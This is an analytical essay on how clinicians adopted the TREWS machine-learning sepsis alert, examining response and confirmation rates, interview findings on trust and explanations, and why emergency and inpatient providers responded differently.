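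The 89% figure has no time limit, so an evaluation entered the next day counts the same as one entered after ten minutes, though only the early one could have sped up treatment. The 73% figure is more useful because doctors measure delays in sepsis treatment in hours.

Either figure is high for this kind of software. Henry and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts, depending on the task and the design. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It attributes this as much to alert fatigue and the burden on clinicians' workflow as to the model's errors. The Epic and TREWS rates are not strictly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from evaluating a patient. But acknowledging an alert normally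 takes less effort than making a diagnosis, so the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The software and the outreach to clinicians both contributed to the high rate. The educators who visited each hospital also recruited clinicians to champion the tool, and weekly emails summarized how providers in different units were responding to alerts. A hospital that installed the same icon and page without this effort might see fewer answers. Each provider's workload was also light. The 1,965 providers who entered at least one evaluation averaged about 14 evaluated alerts each over a study period of 11 months to two years, depending on the hospital.

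Providers responded faster to patients whose treatment had not yet begun. Among the 3,775 flagged sepsis cases that had no earlier antibiotic order and met the preprint's other conditions for studying treatment, 80% had an evaluation within three hours. For the remaining 4,258 flagged cases, the figure works out to 68%. This second group includes patients with earlier antibiotic orders, but also patients who had not yet been assigned a bed and patients who received no antibiotics in the following day. Part of the difference may come from providers who were already treating the patient for sepsis and had little reason to answer an alert about it.

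Some of those providers did answer the alert. A physician who orders antibiotics at nine and confirms an alert at ten has recorded a conclusion they had already reached. The confirmation rate cannot show that detection was early, because it includes alerts that came after treatment had started. Yet Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company announcement from May 2026, cites the fact that physicians confirmed one in three alerts as a sign of "accurate early detection".

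### How well providers separated true alerts from false ones

Providers confirmed 10,644 alerts, or 38% of those they evaluated. The preprint also gives the number of evaluated and confirmed alerts on retrospective sepsis cases. Henry and colleagues do not set these answers out against the retrospective classification in a single table, but the published counts are enough to calculate one:

| | Retrospective sepsis cases | Other patients | All evaluated alerts |
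|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (25%) | 10,644 |
| Not confirmed | 2,215 (29%) | 15,384 (75%) | 17,599 |
| Total | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 |

By the retrospective rules, 27% of these alerts were on patients with sepsis. The share was 51% among alerts that providers confirmed and 13% among those they did not. Providers confirmed 38% of the alerts, and these included 71% of the sepsis cases. Confirming the same number of alerts at random would have included only about 38% of the cases, so the providers were adding information that the alert alone did not contain.

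A likelihood ratio expresses how much a confirmation should change the estimate. It is the confirmation rate among patients with sepsis divided by the rate among patients without it:

0.709 ÷ 0.255 = 2.8

Multiplying the odds of sepsis before the review by this ratio gives the odds after a confirmation. There were 7,603 sepsis cases and 20,640 other patients, so the odds before the review were 0.37. Multiplying by 2.8 raises them to about 1.03, which corresponds to the 51% in the table. A confirmation would leave the odds unchanged if the ratio were 1. By the standards of diagnostic tests, 2.8 is useful but modest, and about half of confirmed alerts were still on patients whom the rules did not classify as having sepsis.

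TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, but providers confirmed a smaller share of cases. Of the 9,805 retrospective sepsis cases in the five hospitals, providers confirmed 5,388 (55%) on the alert page, including 4,311 (44% of all cases) within three hours of the alert. In the remaining cases, TREWS missed the sepsis, nobody answered the alert, or a provider evaluated the patient but did not confirm sepsis. Providers left 29% of the sepsis cases they evaluated unconfirmed.

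Of the 3,348 alerts that providers did not evaluate, 430 (13%) were for retrospective sepsis cases, almost the same share as among the alerts they evaluated but did not confirm. Providers may have left alerts unopened because they could often tell from the patient list that an alert was probably wrong. The counts are not enough to confirm this, because providers also had less time to respond to alerts for patients with short stays, who may have been less likely to have sepsis.

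Not all of the 5,256 confirmations on other patients were mistakes. A provider might correctly attribute a raised creatinine to new kidney damage when the rules attributed it to chronic kidney disease. When the provider was wrong, the patient may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Henry and colleagues say they had no way to measure over-prescription, so the number of patients affected is unknown.

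### Dismissals that may have been correct

The preprint calls its analysis of dismissed alerts on sepsis patients a study of "incorrect" dismissal. That label is accurate only if the patient had sepsis when the provider answered. The provider was judging the patient's condition at that moment, but the researchers classified the whole hospital stay. For example, a man with heart failure might trigger an alert on Monday because of low blood pressure, and his physician might correctly dismiss it. If he then develops sepsis from an infected catheter on Saturday, he is counted retrospectively among the 2,215 sepsis cases with an unconfirmed alert.

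This explanation does not work as well for the 712 dismissals followed by a long course of antibiotics. Those patients started treatment within a day of the alert, so they were not being treated for an infection that began several days later. They belonged to a group of 2,463 patients with timely evaluations. Providers dismissed alerts for 29% of that group, the same share as in the table above. The rate should have been much lower in this group if most of the 2,215 were patients who developed sepsis much later.

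Some of the patients may never have had sepsis. In the 2019 study that introduced the rules, physicians agreed that 79% of the cases they reviewed had it. If the same rate held among the 7,603 evaluated cases, about 1,600 of them were not sepsis. If providers rejected all 1,600, they rejected only about 620 of some 6,000 real cases, or 10%. If they confirmed all 1,600, then all 2,215 unconfirmed cases were real, and they rejected 37% of the real cases. Assuming that providers rejected the mistaken cases at least as often as the real ones, the share of real cases they rejected lies between 10% and 29%.

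Even the 79% may not apply, because Henry and colleagues developed and tested the rules on records from three Maryland hospitals between 2014 and 2018, mostly before any hospital was using TREWS. The rules may become less accurate once an alert can lead clinicians to place the orders that the rules check for.

A negative laboratory culture also does not prove that a provider was right to dismiss an alert. Cultures identify no organism in about half of intensive care patients with sepsis, according to *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, a study of critical care units in the United Kingdom. A physician could review each chart to judge what could have been known at the time of the alert, but the preprint includes no such review of the dismissed alerts.

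### Orders that follow a confirmation

The retrospective rules rely partly on clinicians' orders, so confirming an alert could prompt orders that helped the patient count as a sepsis case, which would make the confirmation look correct. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* lists a similar reliance on antibiotic prescriptions as a limitation, because doctors often prescribe antibiotics before they have proof of infection, and prescribing can vary with unit policy and the individual clinician.

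A provider's response to an alert can affect whether the patient is later counted as having sepsis. For example, two patients could have the same borderline results and the same acute organ dysfunction, but one provider confirms the alert, sends cultures and starts antibiotics, while the other dismisses it and orders nothing. The first patient may then be recorded as a sepsis case and the second as a false alarm. Both providers would appear to be right, although the patients were equally ill and at least one provider was wrong.

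The size of this effect is unknown. If one in ten of the 5,388 confirmed cases counted as sepsis only because of orders that followed the confirmation, then without those orders the share of sepsis cases would fall from 27% to 25% among evaluated alerts and from 51% to 46% among confirmed alerts. Providers would still be sorting the alerts well. About three-quarters of the confirmed cases would have to depend on such orders for confirmed alerts to contain no larger a share of sepsis cases than unconfirmed ones.

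That calculation leaves out the opposite effect, in which a dismissal hides a real case because nobody orders the tests that would have revealed it. Such cases would be counted among the 15,384 apparently correct dismissals. If there were 1,000 of them, providers would have left 3,215 of 8,603 evaluated cases unconfirmed, or 37% instead of 29%. Together, the two effects could make providers' judgment look considerably better than it was, though both would have to be very large to account for the whole difference between confirmed and unconfirmed alerts.

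### Conversations and decisions outside the page

Henry and colleagues recorded what providers entered in TREWS but not what clinicians said to each other or did elsewhere in response to an alert. They acknowledge that a provider might see the icon and start sepsis treatment without using the page. They still consider evaluations a strong measure of adoption because providers entered one for the vast majority of alerts.

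This argument is reasonable for counting responses, because only 11% of alerts had no evaluation. Even if a provider had acted on all of them, the response rate could have risen by no more than 11 percentage points. The 430 unanswered alerts on sepsis cases could include some for patients who were treated promptly and others that nobody noticed.

The missing conversations matter more for explaining why providers answered as they did. In the invented case, the physician might have confirmed the alert because of the starred lactate, the nurse's report of new confusion, or the tenderness in the patient's side. The data would show the same confirmation whichever reason it was.

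## What physicians and nurses said about the factors

The TREWS records show how providers answered alerts but not why. The evidence on why comes from interviews that Henry and colleagues held with 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed, non-teaching community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Most could not explain how the model worked, and they did not think that knowing how it reached its result for a particular patient would change their decisions. They trusted the alert for other reasons, such as having watched it over several months.

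### How the researchers ran the interviews

When the interviews began, the emergency department had used TREWS for 11 months and the rest of the hospital for six. The researchers invited physicians and nurses who had used it for at least six months, then chose a mix of roles and units from those who replied and were available.

| Unit | Physicians | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 4 | 3 |
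| Critical care | 4 | 4 |
| General wards | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

Two graduate research assistants interviewed the clinicians where they worked, for example at a nurses' station or in a private office. They asked prepared questions and could follow up on the answers. One question asked what information, on the page or elsewhere, the clinician considered when evaluating an alert. The answers would be the best available evidence on who read the starred factors, but the published study does not break them down. The team stopped interviewing when no new themes emerged.

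Henry and colleagues analyzed the transcripts with grounded theory, a method that derives themes from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. Three researchers read all the transcripts and labeled passages by topic. They compared their labels and grouped related ones, such as "trust based on experience" and "trust based on peer recommendations", which they placed under "Trust in AI". They then narrowed the analysis to the groups most relevant to the use of machine learning, which left four main themes.

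This method is good at finding the range of reasons people give, but it does not measure how common each one is. Henry and colleagues mostly write that "most" or "several" clinicians held a view, without giving numbers. As is usual in grounded theory, the coders settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed. The full transcripts are not public because readers might identify the participants.

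### What clinicians thought the model did

Most of the clinicians called the model more "sophisticated" than ordinary alert software but could not explain how its logic differed from a fixed rule. Many attributed its better performance to the larger number of measurements it considered. That is part of the reason, but a fixed rule could also use many measurements. TREWS differs because it learned from past records how combinations of measurements and patient history relate to the risk of sepsis.

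Some clinicians wrongly assumed that TREWS, like the old pop-up, checked whether each measurement had passed a set limit. The mistake was understandable because the developers had delayed each alert at that hospital until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Clinicians there would have seen alerts arrive with the kind of abnormality that used to trigger the pop-up.

The stars are not based on fixed limits, so a clinician who expects a cut-off could misread them. If the page starred a systolic blood pressure of 104, for example, a physician might decide that the software had made an error, because the old checklist counted only pressures below 90. Henry and colleagues do not report any case of this kind, and they did not test whether the clinicians could interpret a star correctly.

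Before launch, members of the deployment team met with clinicians to explain how they had developed and validated the alert, what types of information went into it and how to use the page. Several months later, most of the interviewed clinicians still could not describe how TREWS differed from a rule. The study does not report how many of them had attended those meetings.

### The model's reasoning about one patient

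None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some were curious to learn more. But they did not think seeing its logic in an individual case would affect their decisions. One physician thought it was enough for clinicians to know that TREWS is "a machine learning tool and it does data mining".

Understanding the model's calculations did not come up in the interviews as a main reason for using the system, nor did a lack of understanding come up as a barrier. Henry and colleagues had expected a different result, and other researchers had warned that physicians might reject recommendations from a model they could not understand.

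These are clinicians' predictions about their own behavior, and they can be wrong. A physician who sees a star next to a high lactate may order a repeat test and not remember later that the star prompted it. Testing whether explanations affect what clinicians do would take an experiment in which some clinicians see an explanation and others do not.

The study's most direct statement about the stars is that competing demands on clinicians' time limited their ability to explore advanced features of the system, such as the measures of feature importance. This statement has less published support than the main themes, since it appears in the discussion section without a quotation or any indication of how many clinicians mentioned the problem. The meaning of "explore" is also unclear, because the page gave no ranking to study. Clinicians may not have had time to work out what the stars meant,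 or they may have gone straight to the buttons for answering the alert.

A clearer display might help if clinicians wanted to use the stars but were too busy, but it would change little if they saw no use for them. Henry and colleagues recommend research on ways to communicate feature importance more efficiently.

### Checking the alert at the bedside

Physicians described the alert as a reason to look at a patient again. One said it might "make you think of [an] alternative diagnosis", but physicians distinguished this from being swayed by the alert. They said they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with TREWS.

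Physicians trusted their own judgment partly because they could see the patient. An emergency physician remarked that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". A physician at the bedside may notice labored breathing or mottled skin before anyone records it. Physicians highly valued checking an alert against the patient in this way.

Physicians and nurses called TREWS a "second pair of eyes" that could point out a patient or a change they had missed. Clinicians who felt "bombarded with clinical information" welcomed help keeping watch. In the emergency department, staff used the alerts to decide which patient to see next. The system also reminded them of treatment steps with a deadline and helped care teams coordinate.

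Most of these uses do not depend on the stars. A nurse with six patients can use the icon alone to decide whom to visit first. But at the bedside, the nurse may want to know what to look for, and a list that includes low blood pressure and high lactate helps more than an unexplained icon.

### What clinicians based their trust on

Clinicians said they came to understand TREWS better by seeing how it behaved with different kinds of patients. Clinicians can learn this way when the alert tends to be useful, but it is a poor way to measure accuracy. Across the five hospitals in the adoption study, providers who answered alerts evaluated an average of about 14 each, and only about four of those would have been for patients retrospectively identified as having sepsis. Providers also notice false alarms more readily than missed cases, because no icon appears when the system misses a case.

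Many clinicians had started using TREWS because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers built and tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the developers had used for each step and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". That explanation would be the same for every alert, so it does not have to be on the alert page. These clinicians had limited evidence, because the five-hospital adoption data ran until March 2020, almost a year after the last interview.

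After the FDA cleared the Bayesian Health device in 2026, Suchi Saria, whose company sells the system, told Healthcare Brew that the agency's decision was "very meaningful and critical" for building trust. She added that the company can improve outcomes only if clinicians trust the system and act on it.

### Training, champions and local changes

Clinicians had several chances during the rollout to question the team that deployed TREWS. The team recruited champions among the staff, and it refined the model and workflow while TREWS ran only in the emergency department. Both then and after TREWS expanded to inpatient units, team members attended staff meetings and met individually with users who asked for help. Users could also ask why the system had behaved as it did through a feedback button.

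Clinicians valued being able to ask about design choices. One explained that using a tool means "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool", so understanding the creators' motivation was important. Clinicians also appreciated being able to adapt the page and the alert's sensitivity to their own unit and patients. Feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team led to changes such as delaying the alert until organ dysfunction appeared.

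Henry and colleagues suggest that this early involvement, which they describe as unusual for such software, may have made clinicians more receptive. That is plausible, but the hospital made several changes at about the same time. Clinicians got a more accurate alert, a less intrusive design, training, and a team that responded to complaints, and they no longer had a pop-up they disliked. Interviews cannot show how much each change contributed. The consultation could have increased trust by making clinicians feel heard or by producing an alert that suited their work better.

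Trust and experience may also reinforce each other. In the five-hospital data, providers who had recently answered an alert were more likely to answer the next one promptly. In the preprint, Henry and colleagues propose having clinicians practice with TREWS in simulations, so that they become familiar with it before using it with real patients.

### Fears of over-reliance and imposed treatment

Several clinicians worried that automated systems would weaken their profession's skills. One feared that many people would "default to having a tool tell them what to do" and stop assessing patients, and reported having seen this happen. These worries were about other people, whereas the physicians said that they kept control of the decision in their own practice. Both accounts may be accurate, but people notice a colleague's over-reliance more easily than their own, and the interviewers did not observe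 anyone answering an alert.

A factor display could reduce over-reliance on the alerts or increase it. A physician who sees that a starred creatinine has been high for years has a reason to doubt the alert. But a list of abnormal values can make a wrong alert look well supported, especially to someone in a hurry. Henry and colleagues do not separate these effects in the interview study, and the preprint leaves over-reliance to later research.

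Several clinicians were also concerned that regulators might use systems like TREWS to standardize care, even when a clinician disagreed with an alert. They feared that patients would then get unnecessary treatment, particularly if the alert came before a clinician had recognized sepsis. The federal SEP-1 measure already put this kind of pressure on sepsis care, though TREWS itself did not require clinicians to respond to its alerts.

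The interviewers asked what would persuade clinicians to act on an alert before symptoms were apparent. Some wanted evidence from clinical trials, and others wanted cases in which someone dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. A hospital could provide such cases by telling clinicians what happened to patients whose alerts they had dismissed, but neither the interview study nor the preprint describes a routine for doing so.

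### Calculations, stars and patient values

It would be easy to conclude from these interviews that clinicians do not need explanations. But "explanation" can refer to several kinds of information, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others:

| Information | Where clinicians could find it | What the interviews indicate |
|---|---|---|
| How the model calculates risk | In outline, at training sessions | Most did not know and did not see this as an obstacle |
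| Which values most affected this patient's estimate | Stars on the alert page | Lack of time limited their use |
| The patient's own measurements | Alert page and the rest of the chart | No separate finding, but clinicians wanted to verify alerts |
| How the developers built and tested the system | Training sessions, studies and colleagues | Many said this helped them trust it |

The study gives fairly good evidence that these clinicians could work with TREWS without understanding its calculations. They said they could, and they had been doing so for months.

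The study gives much weaker support to the claim that clinicians could have worked without the patient values. Every clinician in the study had a page that listed those values, so nobody could report what it was like to work without them. Clinicians may also have found the values so familiar that they didn't think of them as an explanation, so a physician might say that the model's logic is irrelevant and still look at the lactate every time.

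The interviews also don't establish whether clinicians would have missed the values if the page had shown only a warning. The same results were elsewhere in the chart, so a physician could have found them with more effort.

Henry and colleagues are more favorable to the display in the preprint, where they suggest that giving context for each alert, and so avoiding a "black box" presentation, may have helped adoption. They mention this alongside the system's accuracy, low number of alerts and place in the normal workflow. Kathleen Blake, an adviser quoted in Smith's American Medical Association article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, gives the idea more prominence. She says the researchers "postulate" that clinicians adopted TREWS because it told them which factors had triggered the alert.

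The idea that the contributing factors increased adoption of the alerts remains a hypothesis. All five hospitals used the alert page, so the adoption data contain no comparison group without the factors. The interviews come closest to testing the idea, and in them clinicians gave other reasons for trusting TREWS.

### Who the interviews left out

The participants were probably more favorable to TREWS than the average clinician at their hospital. They had to have used the system for at least six months and replied to the researchers' request to take part. Clinicians who ignored the icon, or who gave up on the page because it was confusing, were less likely to be included. Continuing the research until no new themes appeared does not solve this, because clinicians who never replied may have had views that the participants did not share.

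All seven nurses in the study worked in emergency or critical care, where staff monitor patients more closely than on a ward. Their accounts may not apply to ward nurses. A ward nurse may care for the same patient for a whole shift and be the first to notice a change while the physician is elsewhere. The nurse then has to decide whether a starred value justifies calling the physician.

Even if all 20 people gave the same answer, other clinicians may disagree. If the 20 had been drawn at random from a large group of clinicians and none of them needed to understand the model, up to 14% of the whole group could still need to, because a random sample of 20 would miss a group of that size about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real sample was not random, so the uncertainty is greater.

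The interviewers' connection to the project may have affected the answers too. The interviewers, two research assistants, knew the system, which would have helped them ask informed questions. But clinicians may have softened their criticism if they saw them as part of the TREWS team. All the authors, including two who are entitled to a share of the system's revenue, helped write the interview guide.

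Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one system at one hospital and that the system's favorable reception may be unusual. The interviews are also more than seven years old. According to the preprint, clinicians' attitudes may change as hospitals introduce more software of this kind.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch, which gave no reasons

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital between January and April 2019. The interviews covered Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model that offered no explanations. It sorted emergency patients into colored risk categories on a separate application. A rapid response nurse watched the application from elsewhere in the hospital, reviewed the charts of high-risk patients and telephoned the emergency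 physician.

Experience was an important source of trust, as it was at the TREWS hospital. The nurses grew more confident as they saw the model identify patients who had sepsis. The physicians were more skeptical, and several asked for feedback on cases they had missed but the model had caught.

Some Duke physicians also wanted to know why and how the model had made its prediction. They asked the nurses, who could not answer. One nurse said, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way." Clinicians were especially uncomfortable when the model rated a patient as high risk but they could see no clear signs of sepsis. TREWS clinicians would have faced this less often, because the system alerted them only after a patient showed organ dysfunction.

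Without an explanation, at least one physician came to believe that the model gave great weight to blood cultures, because after every order for one, "sixty minutes later I'll get a phone call from Sepsis Watch". If that was right, the physician's own suspicion of infection was prompting the calls. Sandhu and colleagues do not report whether it was right. A list of factors could have helped to settle the question, although the method behind the TREWS stars, which substitutes one input at a time, can miss an important input.

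The difference between the nurses and the physicians may have had little to do with explanations. The nurses received extensive in-person training, while the physicians heard about the program in faculty meetings and by email. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven physicians. The physicians were also the ones whose work the calls interrupted.

### Clinicians who asked for reasons

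The clearest contrast with the TREWS interviews comes from two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant about CONCERN, a model that predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen. These clinicians wanted to know how the model worked in general and why it had given a patient a particular score. One nurse would look for "what piece of it is causing the algorithm" to rate a patient as unstable.

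CONCERN already had such a display. Clicking on a patient's colored circle opened a page with the five categories of data behind the prediction, their relative importance and the relevant entries from the patient's record. Some clinicians still understood the system poorly. Schwartz and colleagues think the COVID-19 pandemic may have contributed, because it limited in-person training and added to the staff's workload.

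Many clinicians were looking for the single value that had turned a patient's circle yellow or red, but there may be no such value when a model combines many inputs. The TREWS stars are easy to misread in a similar way.

The two sets of interviews may differ partly because the models used different information. CONCERN relies on nurses' documentation, including how often they record vital signs and write notes. A physician can check a blood pressure reading by measuring it again, but can't check the meaning of note frequency by examining the patient. One nurse doubted that note frequency could predict anything, because nurses on that unit wrote one note per shift whether or not anything significant had happened. TREWS listed measurements that clinicians already used to assess sepsis, so its alerts probably raised fewer questions.

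The interview methods also differed. Schwartz and colleagues based their questions on a theory in which understanding is one source of trust, so they were more likely to hear about understanding. They interviewed clinicians by video outside working hours, when the clinicians had time to think about what they would like to know.

Some CONCERN users said they did not need a detailed explanation because the score was only an extra piece of information alongside their own assessment. The TREWS clinicians described their alert in much the same way. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that clinicians will need more explanation from a system that tells them what to do than from one that only draws their attention to a patient.

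Other research also shows that some health professionals, unlike the TREWS clinicians, are concerned about a lack of transparency. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of health professionals' views. It lists a lack of transparency, frequent false alarms and complexity among the reasons some gave for distrusting electronic sepsis warnings.

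Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania included ward nurses, whom the TREWS study lacked, in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022). They asked six bedside nurses and nine physicians and advanced practice providers, most of them ward staff, what they would want from a future sepsis alert. The clinicians wanted to see the variables behind a prediction and supporting information about the patient, particularly trends. One nurse wanted to know how new an abnormality was, and did not want an alert when a patient's heart rate reached 120 on getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks. The published description of the TREWS factor display does not mention trends.

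## Why use differed between emergency departments and inpatient units

Emergency providers were more likely than inpatient providers to evaluate a TREWS alert within three hours. When they evaluated an alert for a patient who had sepsis, they were about half as likely as inpatient providers to dismiss it. Henry and colleagues report both differences in the adoption preprint and suggest several reasons, including more practice with the tool, the routines of emergency care and more time in the electronic record. The data fit some of these reasons much better than others but do not show which matters most.

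### The two regression analyses

The first analysis, of whether a provider evaluated the alert in time, covered the 3,775 flagged sepsis patients who started antibiotics in the 24 hours after the alert. Providers evaluated 3,035 of these alerts within three hours and 740 later or never. The second analysis, of whether the provider dismissed the alert, covered the 2,463 patients with a timely evaluation who then had a long course of antibiotics. Providers confirmed 1,751 of these alerts and dismissed 712.

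The researchers chose the factors in consultation with emergency, intensive care and ward providers who used TREWS. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. The adjusted risk ratio for each factor compares patients who are alike on the other factors in the model.

| Factor | Timely evaluation, adjusted risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Dismissal, adjusted risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
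|---|---|---|
| Emergency provider | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Provider had evaluated an alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
| Many alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many admissions to the unit in the past 3 hours | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Key sepsis signs absent | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 1.28 (1.06–1.45) |
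| High acute severity | 0.97 (0.94–1.01) | 1.46 (1.28–1.66) |
| Patient over 70 | 1.06 (1.03–1.10) | 0.69 (0.60–0.75) |
| Chronic lung, kidney or heart disease that makes large volumes of fluid risky | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 1.08 (0.97–1.22) |

"Emergency provider" means an emergency provider was caring for the patient when the alert came. "Many" alerts or admissions means more than two and more than the unit's median.

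### What the ratios mean for a hundred patients

The preprint does not give separate response rates for the two settings, but the ratios and the overall totals are enough for an estimate. Henry and colleagues write that most first alerts occurred in the emergency department, without giving the share. If it was four in five, the results for 100 similar sepsis patients in each setting would be roughly as follows:

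| | Emergency department | Inpatient units |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated within three hours | 83 | 68 |
| Of these, dismissed | 20 | 34 |
| Of these, confirmed | 63 | 34 |

The gap in confirmations stays near 30 patients for any emergency share between 60% and 90%. This estimate assumes that the dismissal rates for patients with a long course of antibiotics also apply to the other patients.

A ratio of 1.22 looks small next to one of 0.47, partly because most alerts in both settings received a timely evaluation, which left little room for a higher rate. In the emergency department, 17 of every 100 alerts went without a timely evaluation, about half the inpatient figure of 32.

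Dismissals account for more of the gap in confirmations than unevaluated alerts do. If inpatient providers had evaluated 83 alerts but dismissed half of them, they would have confirmed about 42. If they had evaluated only 68 but dismissed them at the emergency department's rate, they would have confirmed about 52. Explaining only why inpatient providers overlooked the icon therefore leaves out the larger part of the difference.

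Inpatient use of TREWS was low compared with use in the emergency departments, but not compared with use of sepsis alerts at another health system. *Alert to Action* reports that staff on the wards of 14 Ochsner Health hospitals acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% that September. Those figures cover all patients who set off an alert, while the TREWS estimate covers only sepsis patients who soon received antibiotics, so part of the gap comes from which patients each team counted.

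### Practice with the alert, or willing users

Emergency providers saw more alerts than inpatient providers and so had more practice with them. At the hospital in the interview study by Henry and colleagues, they had also started using TREWS about four months earlier.

Recent practice does not explain the whole difference, since a difference remains after adjusting for it. Adjusting for all the factors together, including recent practice, moved the ratios for emergency providers from 1.35 to 1.22 for timely evaluation and from 0.39 to 0.47 for dismissal. But the measure of practice is crude, because a provider who had evaluated one alert in the past month counts the same as one who had evaluated twenty. The providers with twenty were probably mostly in the emergency department, so practice may explain more of the gap than the adjustment suggests.

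It is also unclear whether practice changed anyone's behavior. A physician who likes new software might answer one alert in March and another in April without learning anything in between, while one who dislikes it might ignore both and so have no recent evaluation on record. Together, they would produce the same association as a real effect of practice. Researchers could test for a real effect by following the same providers from their first alert to their twentieth, or by offering training to a random half of them. The preprint reports neither comparison.

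Experience can also reduce trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians working with AI, cites studies in which users' trust fell sharply after they saw a system make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. About three-quarters of TREWS alerts were for patients without retrospective sepsis, so providers had many chances to see an error. Any who stopped using TREWS because of these errors would have dropped out of the group with recent experience, making that group look more favorable to TREWS.

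Recent practice made timely evaluation more likely, but a high number of alerts made it slightly less likely. If providers evaluated 82 of 100 alerts in time on a quieter day, the ratio of 0.94 means they evaluated about 77 when the unit had recently had many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found a much stronger effect among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each additional reminder per visit made a clinician 30% less likely to accept any of them, and clinicians who received more repeat reminders about the same patient also accepted fewer. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over the following months.

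Those reminders concerned less urgent matters than sepsis, such as vaccines and routine tests. Still, the findings resemble the TREWS results in that the number of alerts seems to wear clinicians down more than long familiarity with an alert does. Emergency department staff get more practice but also more alerts, and the two effects may partly cancel out.

### What providers already knew about the patient

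Emergency providers usually see patients early, when little is known about them, so an alert adds more information. A ward physician who has treated a patient for four days may already have an explanation for low blood pressure, such as a new heart drug, and so dismiss the alert.

The ward physician's extra knowledge could explain dismissals as well as unanswered alerts, while an overlooked icon could explain only the latter. That knowledge could lead to better decisions or to false confidence. All 712 dismissals were on cases retrospectively labeled as sepsis, which makes false confidence more likely, though the labeling rules are sometimes wrong. A useful check would be to compare inpatients whose alert came on the first day with those whose alert came on the fifth. The preprint does not include this comparison or list time since arrival among its factors.

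Patient selection may also have widened the gap. The analysis excluded anyone with an earlier antibiotic order. The remaining emergency patients would still include many obvious cases in which the icon appeared shortly before the physician would have ordered antibiotics anyway. On the wards, the exclusion would have removed many of the obvious cases, because patients admitted with sepsis often start antibiotics before they leave the emergency department. More of the remaining ward patients would have had infections that began in the hospital or sepsis that nobody had suspected.

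Providers would probably dismiss more alerts in the second group even if emergency and ward staff judged identical patients the same way. Adjusting for severity, age and three signs of sepsis removes some of this difference, but it can't account for everything that makes a case obvious to a physician at the bedside.

The same exclusion does rule out one explanation. Clinicians often complain about sepsis alerts for patients who are already on treatment. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed residents and fellows at a Pennsylvania hospital about a rule-based pop-up that worked identically in emergency and inpatient settings. Of the 67 who answered questions about why the hospital's sepsis tools were unhelpful, 46 said the alerts were redundant for this reason. In everyday use, redundant alerts may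 well lower inpatient response to TREWS, but they can't explain the gap in an analysis that excludes patients with earlier antibiotic orders. (The survey can't show whether the two settings differ, because only four of its 92 respondents were in emergency medicine.)

### Sepsis protocols and time in the record

Emergency departments place more emphasis on standard sepsis treatment, according to Henry and colleagues, partly because of the federal SEP-1 measure. An emergency physician who already follows a sepsis protocol can treat the alert as the start of a familiar routine, which could make them more willing to answer and confirm it. But all five hospitals worked under SEP-1, and the preprint does not record how closely each unit followed a protocol, so this idea is untested.

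A protocol can also lead providers to dismiss alerts rather than confirm them, to avoid giving large volumes of fluid to patients whom the fluid could harm. The dismissal ratio for these patients was 1.08, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.22. Avoiding fluids was therefore not a large influence on dismissals overall, although the data are consistent with a modest one.

Emergency providers return to the record more consistently during a shift, while a ward physician on rounds might not see the alert icon for an hour or two. This difference is a good explanation for late or missing evaluations, and researchers could test it with the record's log of when each user was active. It does not explain dismissals well, because a provider who dismisses an alert has already seen it.

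The clinician's task when the alert appears matters, as well as how often they look. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that arrived while they were opening a chart for another purpose. The TREWS icon did not interrupt anyone in this way. But a ward physician who opens a chart to arrange a discharge may still be less ready to consider a new diagnosis than an emergency physician who is trying to find out what is wrong.

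### Workload

Henry and colleagues use workload to explain two opposite results. They suggest that emergency providers, who see more patients and have less information about each, rely more on automated help when they are busy, and that busy providers on evening and night shifts dismissed alerts to save time. Both could be true, since a hurried physician may welcome help deciding whom to see but resent the documentation. But because workload could explain either result, the explanation needs independent evidence.

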